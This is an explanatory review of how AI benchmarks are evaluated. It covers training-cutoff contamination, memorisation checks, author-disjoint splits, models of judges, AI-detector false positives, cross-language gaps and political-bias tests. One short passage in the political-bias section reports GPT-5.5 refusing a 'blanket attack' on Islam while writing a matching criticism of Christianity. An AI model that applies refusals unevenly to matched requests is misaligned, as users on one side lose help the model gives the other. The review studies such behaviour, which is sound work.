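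In other benchmarks, the difficulty of the problems affects the comparison. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares three models on competition problems from before and after their cutoffs. All three did better on the older problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 14.4%, but in some competitions the results were mixed or reversed. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on compiler bugs that developers fixed after the models' release, possibly because fewer of those bugs were difficult.

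Training data may also contain less about newer subjects. *LibEvoBench* (2026) covers code that uses successive versions of software libraries. GPT-5.5's cutoff is later than every version in the benchmark, yet its scores were lower for newer versions on the parts of the libraries that had changed, while staying flat on the rest. For models with cutoffs in the middle of the range, scores on the changing parts fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it. The paper attributes the decline to how much code for each version existed by the time of training, rather than to the cutoff itself.

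### Telling memorisation from other causes

One way to check for memorisation is to alter the problems, so that a memorised answer no longer works. *AlgoBench* (2026) reports GPT-4o's scores on original programming problems and how far they fell on altered versions, from which the altered scores follow:

| Year of problem | Original | Altered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% | 38.2 |
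| 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% | 23.1 |

GPT-4o scored only 3.5 points lower on the altered problems from 2024 than on those from 2020, so difficulty explains little of the 18.6-point drop on the originals. But it also scored 23.1 points lower on the altered 2024 problems than on the original ones, which it can hardly have memorised, so the altered versions are probably harder in themselves. Subtracting those 23.1 points from the 38.2-point drop on the 2020 problems gives a rough estimate of about 15 points for what memorisation added in 2020.

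The same caution applies to newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score on 89 coding tasks fell from 75.8% to 62.5% when the tasks were changed slightly, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. More direct evidence comes from base models, which have not yet gone through the later stages of training. Some reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

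Human scores are another way to check difficulty. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. They graded the answers with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Questions resolved | Models | Human forecasters |
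|---|---|---|
| Before all the models' cutoffs | 0.11 | 0.232 |
| After all the models' cutoffs | 0.24 | 0.243 |

People found the two sets about equally hard, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap in the models' performance. Telling the models to use only what they could have known before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff came after the questions, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff came before them, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, the models scored about the same. Harder questions therefore can't explain the gap, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had also read more background news from those months, which would help even without the answers.

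Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that background knowledge alone can make a model fail the usual check. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions at the middle date. Four of the five did better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to human forecasts, which made them look contaminated. A model's knowledge becomes more outdated further from its cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as memorisation. Li and colleagues found a gap of 0.13, about twice the largest gap here, so outdated knowledge is unlikely to account for all of it.

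Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate the two causes. They write a model's observed error as

m = m₀ − L

where m₀ is the error it would make without memorised answers and L is the reduction that memorisation brings. After the cutoff, L is zero. Before it, an observed error of 0.15 could mean an honest error of 0.15 and no memorisation, or an honest error of 0.20 and a reduction of 0.05. More questions don't help, because they only measure m more precisely.

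Even a faint memory of the outcome lowers a model's squared error. If the memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would otherwise have been to the true outcome, the squared error falls to (1 − w)² of its original value. Moving halfway therefore removes 75% of the squared error.

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate L. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because memorisation stops at a date while knowledge fades gradually. The second is to subtract the change in error of a control model that has not seen the answers. To test the jump method, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, and included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. That copy's scores jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy.

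They then applied these methods to real models:

- On dated coding problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, had jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at their own cutoffs and no significant jumps at other models' cutoffs.
- On forecasting questions, five newer models all seemed to do better before the test date, but none had a significant advantage after comparison with a control model. Effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10 could have escaped notice.
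- GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time. The comparison had only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump (0.034) that was not significant.

Some benchmarks have almost no items from after a model's cutoff. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs, most of which developers fixed before 2023. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the bugs whose fixes were still in the public code at a model's cutoff. This lowered the success rate by 42.5% for a 2023 model and by 5.2% for one from 2025. On bugs that take a person one to four hours, the success rates of the ten leading systems all fell by at least 20%, but each figure is based on 25 or fewer remaining bugs. One system using Claude 4 Sonnet fixed 14 of the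 original 42 bugs and 6 of the remaining 25, about two fewer than expected from its original rate. The remaining bugs may also be harder, because they tend to be in code that developers have since rewritten.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) applies a similar check to financial forecasts, using an estimate of how likely the model is to recall each outcome. The model's forecasts of companies' capital spending were more informative when it was more likely to recall the outcome, but only for quarters before the cutoff, and even then the link was barely significant.

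A developer can train a model with and without the contaminated data and compare the scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes such a comparison. Removing the contaminated data substantially lowered some scores, including on the reading test DROP, but made no difference on a set of programming problems where the model scored close to zero either way. For DROP, the developers removed over 60,000 training examples, so the model may have lost useful training data as well as memorised answers.

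A benchmark may be contaminated even if scores don't drop after a model's training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored 2.2 points higher, on average, on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers, the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs. These drops are small, but rewording the problems in LiveCodeBench, an established coding benchmark, also removed a clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

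They also examined 40 papers that were definitely in the training data of an open model, OLMo 2. For each question, they estimated which training documents had most influenced the answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones, so rewriting can hide signs of contamination even when the model was trained on the source paper.

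All of these comparisons depend on knowing the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in November 2023, but gave the meeting's date when the prompt stated that its cutoff was in that month. The date may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed the visit in October. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as a safer limit.

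Little test data is newer than recent models' training cutoffs. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (October 2026), the latest stated cutoffs are in June 2026, and DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state none in the sources it examines. FairLex has 1,000 European Court test cases from three years. At that rate, six months of new judgments would provide fewer than 170 cases.

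## What does splitting by author, judge or publisher show?

Texts by the same author tend to share vocabulary, phrasing and subject matter, and a model can exploit this without learning the task. Suppose two judges each write half of a court's judgments. One finds a violation in 90% of cases and the other in 10%. A model that has only learned to recognize each judge's style and predict that judge's usual ruling will get 90% of the rulings right on a random split, but it can only guess on a third judge's cases.

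An author-disjoint split puts all of an author's items in either the training set or the test set, so recognising an author from the training data no longer helps a model on the test set. The same method works for publishers, or for the people who write a benchmark's questions.

### Recognising the publisher

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, trained models to classify news articles as left, centre or right. They collected 34,737 articles by 73 publishers from AllSides, which labels the political leaning of individual articles. For 97% of the articles, the label matched the publisher's own leaning, so a model could do very well just by identifying the publisher. They deleted author and publisher names from the text to remove the most obvious clues.

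Their test set had 1,200 articles from 12 publishers. They trained BERT once with other articles from those 12 publishers and once without, and then tried to improve the second version:

| Training | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test publishers included | 80.2 | 79.8% |
| Test publishers held out | 35.5 | 36.8% |
| Held out, with adversarial removal | 43.9 | 46.2% |
| Held out, with triplet loss | 48.3 | 51.4% |
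| Held out, with triplet loss and follower profiles | 64.3 | 72.0% |

The test articles were the same each time, so their difficulty can't explain the 45-point drop in macro-F1. With the test publishers held out of training, BERT was less accurate than a program that always gave the most common answer (41.7%). When the researchers trained BERT to name the publisher, it picked the right one out of 73 for 80% of articles. They trained each model only once and tested on only 12 publishers, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. However, the score of an older type of network also fell, by 34 points.

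Adversarial removal is the method that Chalkidis and colleagues later tried on court cases, here applied to publishers. The triplet loss works on three articles about the same topic. Article p has the same leaning as article a but a different publisher, while article n has the same publisher as a but a different leaning. Training minimises

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two articles in the model's internal representation and ε is a margin. This pulls articles with the same leaning together and pushes apart articles that share only a publisher.

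Adding the profiles of each publisher's Twitter followers gave the largest improvement. Those profiles alone gave a macro-F1 of 60.3. The best system therefore still relied mostly on who had published the article, but it could now do this for publishers that were not in its training data.

### Recognising the question writer

Many language benchmarks consist of questions written by a small group of paid workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used BERT to examine three of these benchmarks in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* The smallest, OpenBookQA, had 5,457 science questions by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA had 11,096 questions by 132 people. In MNLI, 380 people wrote about 400,000 sentences, and the model had to decide whether each one followed from another sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

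Including the writer's identity in BERT's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. A smaller rise on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. BERT could also identify the most prolific writers from their questions alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, but it did poorly at this on MNLI.

The researchers then held out groups of five less prolific writers and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. On CommonsenseQA, the differences ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5 and varied widely between repeated runs.

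A drop like this might only mean that the held-out writers wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most prolific writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, a few examples should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliarity with the writer had been lowering the model's accuracy. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the differences there.

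Both studies used BERT, so their figures describe models from 2019 and 2020. Author-disjoint splits are still in use. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting which answers readers find helpful on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. No user appears in more than one of its training, validation and test sets.

### Models of individual judges

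A judge's identity can also help predict the outcome of a case. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, describes an experiment in which Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted European Court rulings from the judges' surnames alone and were right 65% of the time. The judge elected for the respondent state always sits on the case, so the surnames also indicate the state, which could help predict the ruling even if the judges didn't cause it.

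Zambrano tried to isolate individual judges using child custody rulings from French courts of appeal. The data contain 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, one for each child. The child lives with the mother in 67% of rulings and with the father in 22%, and the parents share custody in 10%. A language model, Llama 3.3, extracted facts from each judgment, including the parents' requests, the child's wishes, any abuse, and the parents' work and housing. Three standard machine-learning methods (random forest, XGBoost and support vector classification) then predicted the outcome from those facts.

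Zambrano trained a "specialist" model for each of the thirteen judges with more than 300 rulings, using 80% of the judge's rulings for training and the rest for testing. Zambrano also trained a "generalist" model on the other judges' 11,975 rulings, with the same 80/20 split. French law forbids using judges' names to analyse or predict their behaviour, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words such as "Orillon".

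The best specialist had a macro-F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best generalist. Zambrano concluded that judges have stable individual patterns that don't transfer to other judges, and that who decides a case affects its outcome.

### Does the ten-point lead hold up?

The two headline scores come from different methods and different cases. The specialist was scored on 63 of Orillon's rulings, and the generalist on 2,376 rulings by other judges.

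The 92.85% is the best of 78 specialist scores, which come from 13 judges, three methods and two runs with slightly different training settings. Comparing averages reduces the specialists' lead from ten points to two, since their 78 scores average 82.7% and the generalist's six average 80.9%. In the run that scored 92.85%, the model got 60 of Orillon's 63 rulings right. In the other run, the same method got 57 right and its macro-F1 was 86.54%. A difference of three rulings changed the score this much because only seven of the 63 rulings gave shared custody, and that label counts for a third of macro-F1.

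Zambrano also tested the models on one another's cases, which allows a fairer comparison. On the same judge's rulings, the specialist beat the generalist for all 13 judges with random forest and for nine of 13 with each of the other methods. The specialist's average lead was about five points with random forest, three with XGBoost and six with support vector classification. For Orillon, the judge with the record score, the generalist did better with that same method in the second run, scoring 88.59% against the specialist's 86.54%.

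The claim that a judge's patterns don't transfer is weaker. Specialist models usually did worse on other judges' cases, but for seven of the 13 judges, at least one other judge's random-forest model did better than the judge's own. A model trained on a judge in Besançon scored 92.14% on the rulings of a judge in Saint-Denis, Réunion, whose own model scored 84.68%. These are also the best of many results on small test sets, where a score above 90% can easily arise, so they don't show that the Besançon model is really better.

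### Do the judges decide differently?

A lead of three to six points on the same cases is still worth explaining, and individual judgment is only one possibility.

Siblings may be another. The 13 judges' 6,962 rulings came from only 3,807 cases, and Zambrano held back a fifth of the rulings for testing without mentioning any step to keep siblings together. A test ruling might therefore concern a child whose sibling is in the specialist's training data, with the same parents and often, presumably, the same outcome. The generalist would get this help only on its own test set, not on these judges' cases. It did score three to four points higher on its own test set, but it had also seen some of that set's judges in training. Keeping all the children in a case on one side of the split would remove this problem.

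Writing style could also give the specialist an advantage, even though it never sees the full text. Llama extracted the facts from a judgment that the court wrote after deciding the case. If one judge mentions a father's housing only when it counts against him, the presence of that fact is a clue to the outcome. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against 500 hand-labelled rulings but did not check the extracted facts in this way.

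Differences in outcome rates are less of a problem for the comparison, because two models tested on the same cases also get the same mix of outcomes. Orillon's mix was close to the overall one, and Zambrano resampled the training data so that the three outcomes were about equally common. But the rates themselves are weak evidence that judges differ. Mothers received custody in 58% of one judge's rulings and 75% of another's, which could reflect what the parents asked for, since French judges may rule only on the parties' requests. Removing the parents' requests and the child's wishes lowered the generalist random forest's macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.61.

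Most of the judges also sat in a single city, so a specialist may learn about local families or the court's habits. A model trained on the judge's colleagues at the same court would be a better comparison than one trained on judges from all over France. Even within a court, judges may receive different kinds of cases. Zambrano cites a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta of asylum decisions in which vulnerable claimants were more likely to come before judges who rarely granted asylum.

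Zambrano acknowledges that the database may be incomplete and that some judges' training sets had gaps, but found unbroken sequences of decisions for most judges. The study also leaves out 966 rulings with rarer outcomes. It is unclear whether these omissions favour either kind of model.

The results suggest that a judge's past rulings can help predict that judge's later ones, though part of the benefit may come from sibling cases. They don't show that two judges would decide the same case differently. Zambrano notes that giving several judges the same file would test this directly, but found it impractical to recruit them.

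### AI detectors and writers' first language

Author metadata can also show whether a system treats some writers worse than others. The best-known example involves programs that estimate whether a text is AI-generated. A false positive, meaning a human-written text labeled as AI-generated, can lead to a student being accused of cheating.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students taking the TOEFL language test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the same essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, and also tested it on Czech essays:

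| Essays | Detector | False positives, non-native writers | False positives, native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Seven detectors, 2023 (average) | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| English | Plagramme | 23.1% | 0% |
| Czech, general | Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Czech, advanced | Plagramme | 0% | 3.5% |

The newer detector showed a much smaller gap in English, but the gap was still large. The differences in Czech were not significant, and the advanced groups had only 29 essays each. Other recent evidence also suggests that the problem remains in English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and colleagues of sixteen detectors, in which essays by learners of English were more likely to be labelled as AI-written. But the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of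 Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

All of these comparisons use different texts for the two groups. The TOEFL candidates and the American eighth-graders differed in age and assignment as well as first language. File preparation can also affect the results. One detector trained by Al Ali and colleagues wrongly flagged 47.6% of non-native Czech essays and 28.4% of native ones. The native essays contained non-breaking spaces. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate for native writers rose to 57.6%, and the gap reversed.

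The non-native English essays were more predictable than the native ones, which fits a common explanation for the English gap, that learners use simpler and more predictable wording, as AI systems do. But predictability had almost no correlation with Plagramme's output for these essays, so something else must explain its remaining gap. The explanation also fits the Czech results less well, since non-native Czech essays were less predictable than native ones, probably because grammatical errors are harder to predict.

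### Changing the wording or the name

Researchers can avoid comparing different texts by testing the same text before and after editing it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the 2023 researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' wording sound more native. The detectors then flagged fewer of them as AI-written, even though ChatGPT had now helped to write them. Simplifying the American essays led the detectors to flag more of them.

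Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, did this on a much larger scale with human editors. They used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each before and after professional editing by a native speaker. Most dated from before 2023, so any AI label on those counted as a false positive. On these older documents, editing raised the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. A second table in the paper gives changes in the same directions but of somewhat different sizes.

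More native-sounding English therefore doesn't reliably protect a writer from a false accusation, because its effect depends on the detector. Across the 13 detectors, false-positive rates on the same documents ranged from 0% to 100%, but Park and colleagues used one threshold for all of them, which may partly explain the extreme rates. Their study includes no native English writers, so it measures the effect of editing, not the gap between native and non-native writers.

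Editing a text changes what the system judges, so researchers can test whether the system responds to the author's identity by changing only the name or affiliation. *LLMs on Trial* similarly changed non-legal details in court cases. *Prestige over merit* (2025) uses this method to test AI peer review, in which a language model assesses a scientific paper, and its main finding is that the model favors prestige over merit.

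Human reviewers, the baseline for comparison, also tend to favour authors from prestigious institutions when they can see the affiliation. Hiding names only partly prevents this, because reviewers often recognise senior researchers anyway. A language model might also recognise authors whose names are hidden, since BERT could usually identify a news article's publisher after Baly and colleagues had removed the names.

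## What does splitting by country, language or political side show?

A model can do well on questions about the United States in English and badly on questions about Nigeria in Yoruba. The model may lack facts about Nigeria or process Yoruba poorly, the translation may be bad, or the Nigerian questions may be harder. Researchers have to change one thing at a time to tell these causes apart.

### Separating facts, language and translation

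Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo*, a benchmark of 500 questions in each of 31 languages. They took the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, dropped topics that are well known worldwide, and had native speakers write questions about the rest. Human translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and the other languages' questions into English. Google Translate produced a second version of each translation.

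The parity score, called the gap, is a model's score in its best language minus its score in its worst. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer.

| Model (2024) | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 2.5 | 8.0 |

The first three models have almost the same average, but GPT-4o's scores vary much more across languages. Qwen has the smallest gap between its best and worst languages because it got almost nothing right in any of them. Each language has 250 questions, so a model averaging 34% would show a gap of about 12 points by chance even if all 31 languages were equally hard. The leading models' gaps are far larger.

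The gap doesn't show why a language scores badly, because each language has its own questions. Tagalog had the second-highest average, probably because its questions were easier. The translated versions allow cleaner comparisons:

| What changes | What stays the same | Result for the three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question (local language or English) | Facts | On average 3 to 6 points higher in the local language |
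| Facts (local questions or translated English ones) | Language | Differences of up to 22 points in a single language, in either direction |
| Translator (human or machine) | Facts and language | On average 4 to 6 points lower with machine translation |

The first result is surprising, since these models are generally stronger in English. It suggests that some of what a model learns in one language is hard for it to use in another. Of the questions that the best models answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, local or English, they answered only 46% correctly in both. Bengali was an exception. The models' scores on the Bengali questions ranked 26th among the 31 languages when the questions were in Bengali, but 4th when the same questions were in English, so the models' weak Bengali lowered their scores more than the difficulty of the questions did.

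A benchmark translated from English ranked the models in the same order as the local questions. A developer could therefore use a translated benchmark to choose a model, but not to decide in which languages a model needs to improve.

A score gap between languages can also come from something unrelated to language or knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because it phrased its answers in a way that the scoring program couldn't parse. This made it seem 24 points better in local languages than in English.

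### The same questions about three countries

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, varied country and language together. They wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, and asked each one about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in five languages. These are the average accuracies of eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in the languages with the highest and lowest scores:

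| Language of the question | Nigeria | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% |
| Yoruba | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% |

Afolabi and colleagues concluded that missing knowledge matters much more than language. In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on those about Britain or the United States, while switching from English to Yoruba lowered their scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points. But the switch lowered their scores on the British and American questions by 22 to 24 points. The losses are much more consistent as percentages. Switching to Yoruba reduced the number of correct answers by 44% to 47% for every country, and the models gave about 60% fewer correct answers about Nigeria than about the other two countries in either language. Country still has the larger effect, but the difference is smaller than the threefold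 gap between 30 points and 9.

The researchers also asked the questions in Nigerian languages and requested the answers in English. This changed the average scores by less than two points, and they concluded that the models lacked the facts. But the models got more of the same facts right when the question was in English, so they may have trouble interpreting a question in Yoruba or retrieving a fact in response to it.

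The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.6 scored 28% on Nigeria in English and 31% in Igbo, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 2%.

Some of the Nigerian facts may have been too new for the models. Of the 100 answers, 81 come from one report on a 2024 health survey. Afolabi and colleagues rule out this explanation because the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census (9.2% against 8.6%), but only three questions draw on that census. The British and American figures are mostly from the 2020s too, so recency is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

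The size of the gap between countries also depends on the kind of fact tested. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries, it scored 95.8% on culture, 97.7% on politics and 26.0% on official statistics. This may be why Afri-MCQA, a benchmark of everyday African culture, found instead that language was the main problem. Models already know much of the culture, so their scores can fall further when the questions are in an unfamiliar language.

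Comparing places that share a language also helps isolate the effect of country. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tests models on regional vocabulary with yes-or-no questions. Eight of the ten models scored highest for Spain, while Llama 3.1 8B did best on Peru and Qwen2.5 7B on Mexico. Scores by country don't always follow scores by language. In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), GPT-4 did better on questions about India and China than on those about Spain, Mexico and Russia, even though Hindi and Chinese were among its weaker languages.

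### Liberal and conservative rulings

A country or language is usually easy to record, but someone has to decide what counts as liberal or conservative. FairLex treats the political direction of a US Supreme Court decision as metadata, while *Super-SCOTUS* (Fang, Cohn and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the label that a model has to predict.

They trained versions of BERT on cases from 1955 to 2002 and tested them on 536 cases from 2011 to 2019. One version read the oral argument, in which lawyers answer the justices' questions before the decision. Another read the syllabus, a summary that the court's staff write afterwards. Macro-F1 was 56.3 for the oral arguments and 65.9 for the syllabus, compared with 50.0 for random guessing. The slices differed much more:

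| Slice | Oral argument | Syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% of justices in the majority | 48.9 | 78.5 |
| 90–100% of justices in the majority | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| Civil rights cases | 51.1 | 77.4 |
| First Amendment cases | 68.3 | 65.3 |

With the syllabus, the model did best on divided votes and little better than guessing on nearly unanimous ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because unanimous rulings reflect less political leaning. A simpler explanation may be that the model recognised the justices, much as other models recognised publishers and question writers. A syllabus normally ends by listing which justices joined the opinion and which dissented, and this model read only the last 510 tokens (words or pieces of words). Those names can reveal which side won in a five-to-four case, but not in a unanimous one.

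The meaning of "liberal" also changes with the subject. The legal experts who label the decisions can count a ruling for the accused, and so against the state, as liberal in a criminal case, but a ruling in favour of government regulation as liberal in an economic case. A gap between liberal and conservative decisions, like the one in FairLex that reversed in the later study, may therefore come from different proportions of criminal and economic cases.

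Splits by the court's majority or the party in government are also hard to interpret, because both depend on the date. If a model does worse on rulings from years with a conservative majority, the reason may be that those years also had different justices, laws and kinds of dispute. Comparing cases on one issue from just before and after the majority changed would remove some of these differences but leave far fewer cases.

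### Split votes at the European Court

Liberal and conservative labels would not work well at the European Court of Human Rights, because its judges come from 46 countries with different political divisions, serve limited terms and sit in changing panels. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) instead studied the judges' disagreements, using about 11,000 cases. Only about 7% of the votes on alleged violations were split, and most split votes on seven-judge panels had a single dissenter.

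They measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of judges voting each way. Entropy is zero for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for six to one, 0.60 for five to two and 0.68 for four to three.

Earlier legal research had suggested that judges disagree more about high-reputation states, meaning established democracies. Xu and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.51 for these states and 0.48 for the others. These averages must cover only split votes, because including unanimous ones would bring them close to zero. They therefore show that judges split slightly more evenly over high-reputation states, but not that they split more often. The difference is also small. Changing one in every six 6–1 votes to 5–2 would produce about the same increase.

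"Reputation" is also an imprecise name for the groups. According to the paper's appendix, Xu and colleagues divided the states as FairLex did, into Central and Eastern Europe and the rest. The difference in votes could come from reputation or from the kinds of complaint that arise in each region.

They then trained a model to predict which alleged violations the court would confirm. Its F1, averaged over the articles of the Convention, was 69.3 for unanimous votes and 53.7 for split ones, though the test set had only 112 split votes. If one group of states has more contested cases, a model will probably score lower on that group even if it treats all states alike.

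### Texts by political parties

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested whether models find some parties' texts harder to predict than others'. They used perplexity, defined for a text t of L tokens as

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

where P(t) is the probability that the model gives to the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

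They matched the parties' text lengths in two collections, one of election manifestos and one of parliamentary speeches, because longer texts are easier to predict. They then used the manifestos and a similar measure based on characters to rank five party families in each of ten languages. The family easiest to predict got 4 points and the hardest got 0, so equal treatment would give an average of 2. Across ten models, social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8. Conservatives usually came second, so the order did not simply run from left to right.

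The results for individual parties depended on the type of text. The next table gives the average number of bits Llama 3.1 70B needed to encode a text by each of five Portuguese parties. Lower figures mean more predictable texts, and figures can be compared only within a column.

| Party | Speeches | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party (centre-left) | 521 | 117 |
| People–Animals–Nature | 570 | 113 |
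| Livre (left and green) | 598 | 122 |
| CDS (conservative) | 596 | 124 |
| Chega (far right) | 592 | 141 |

Chega had by far the least predictable manifesto, but its speeches were slightly more predictable than those of Livre and CDS. The Socialists, who governed Portugal from 2015 to 2024, had the most predictable speeches. Ministers and their supporters may use more routine language than the opposition, in which case the gap would depend on which party governs and could change after an election.

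Lerner and Yvon also tested the models on European Parliament debates from 2009 to 2011, and concluded that models favour the two big traditional groups over the smaller ones. But Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small Eurosceptic group that included the UK Independence Party, was 17.9, almost the same as for the two big groups, the Socialists and Democrats (17.7) and the centre-right European People's Party (17.8). The other groups ranged from 19.7 to 21.7. Neither a group's size nor its place on the political spectrum explains this order.

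High perplexity alone doesn't show that a model is unfair to a party, since some parties write less predictably than others. High perplexity matters more if it leads to worse results for that party. Groups with higher perplexity also tended to get worse machine translations, but the correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.88 and are based on only eight groups, so the weaker ones could be due to chance.

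### Requests from opposite sides

Researchers can also write matching requests from two political sides instead of comparing existing texts, as Anthropic did in November 2025. A pair of left-leaning and right-leaning prompts passes if the model engages equally well with both. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

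In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran this test on newer models and added one of their own, which uses 50 pairs of topics such as socialism and capitalism. A language model judges the two answers for "sentiment consistency" by looking for differences in tone and framing, and for "helpfulness consistency" by rating how helpful each answer is.

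| Model | Anthropic's test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks fair on one test and biased on another because the tests measure different things. A model can help both political sides and still add more warnings or use harsher wording for one of them.

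Phan and colleagues calculate helpfulness consistency by rating each answer separately and averaging the ratings. Despite its name, the measure doesn't compare the two sides, so a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right would get the same score as one that half-helps both.

Scores can also depend on which model grades the answers. Anthropic used Claude, while Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5, so the difference between Grok 4's 96% and Grok 4.3's 53% could come partly from the grading. When Anthropic regraded a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5, the results differed most for Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which an answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

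The pairs also need justifying, because whether a difference in answers favours the left depends on the country. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point criticism of Christianity but refused a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering to criticise specific laws and movements instead. Phan and colleagues treat Islam as the left-coded topic and Christianity as the right-coded one. That fits American politics, but in Turkey or Pakistan, conservatives are the ones more likely to defend Islam.

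### Swapping the countries

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law by attacking or harming another, then swapped the two countries' names. Because only the names changed, they avoided the problem of matching different topics. Seven open-weight models had to classify the act, rate its severity and defend each side. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how differently each model treated the two versions, from 0 (no difference) to 15.

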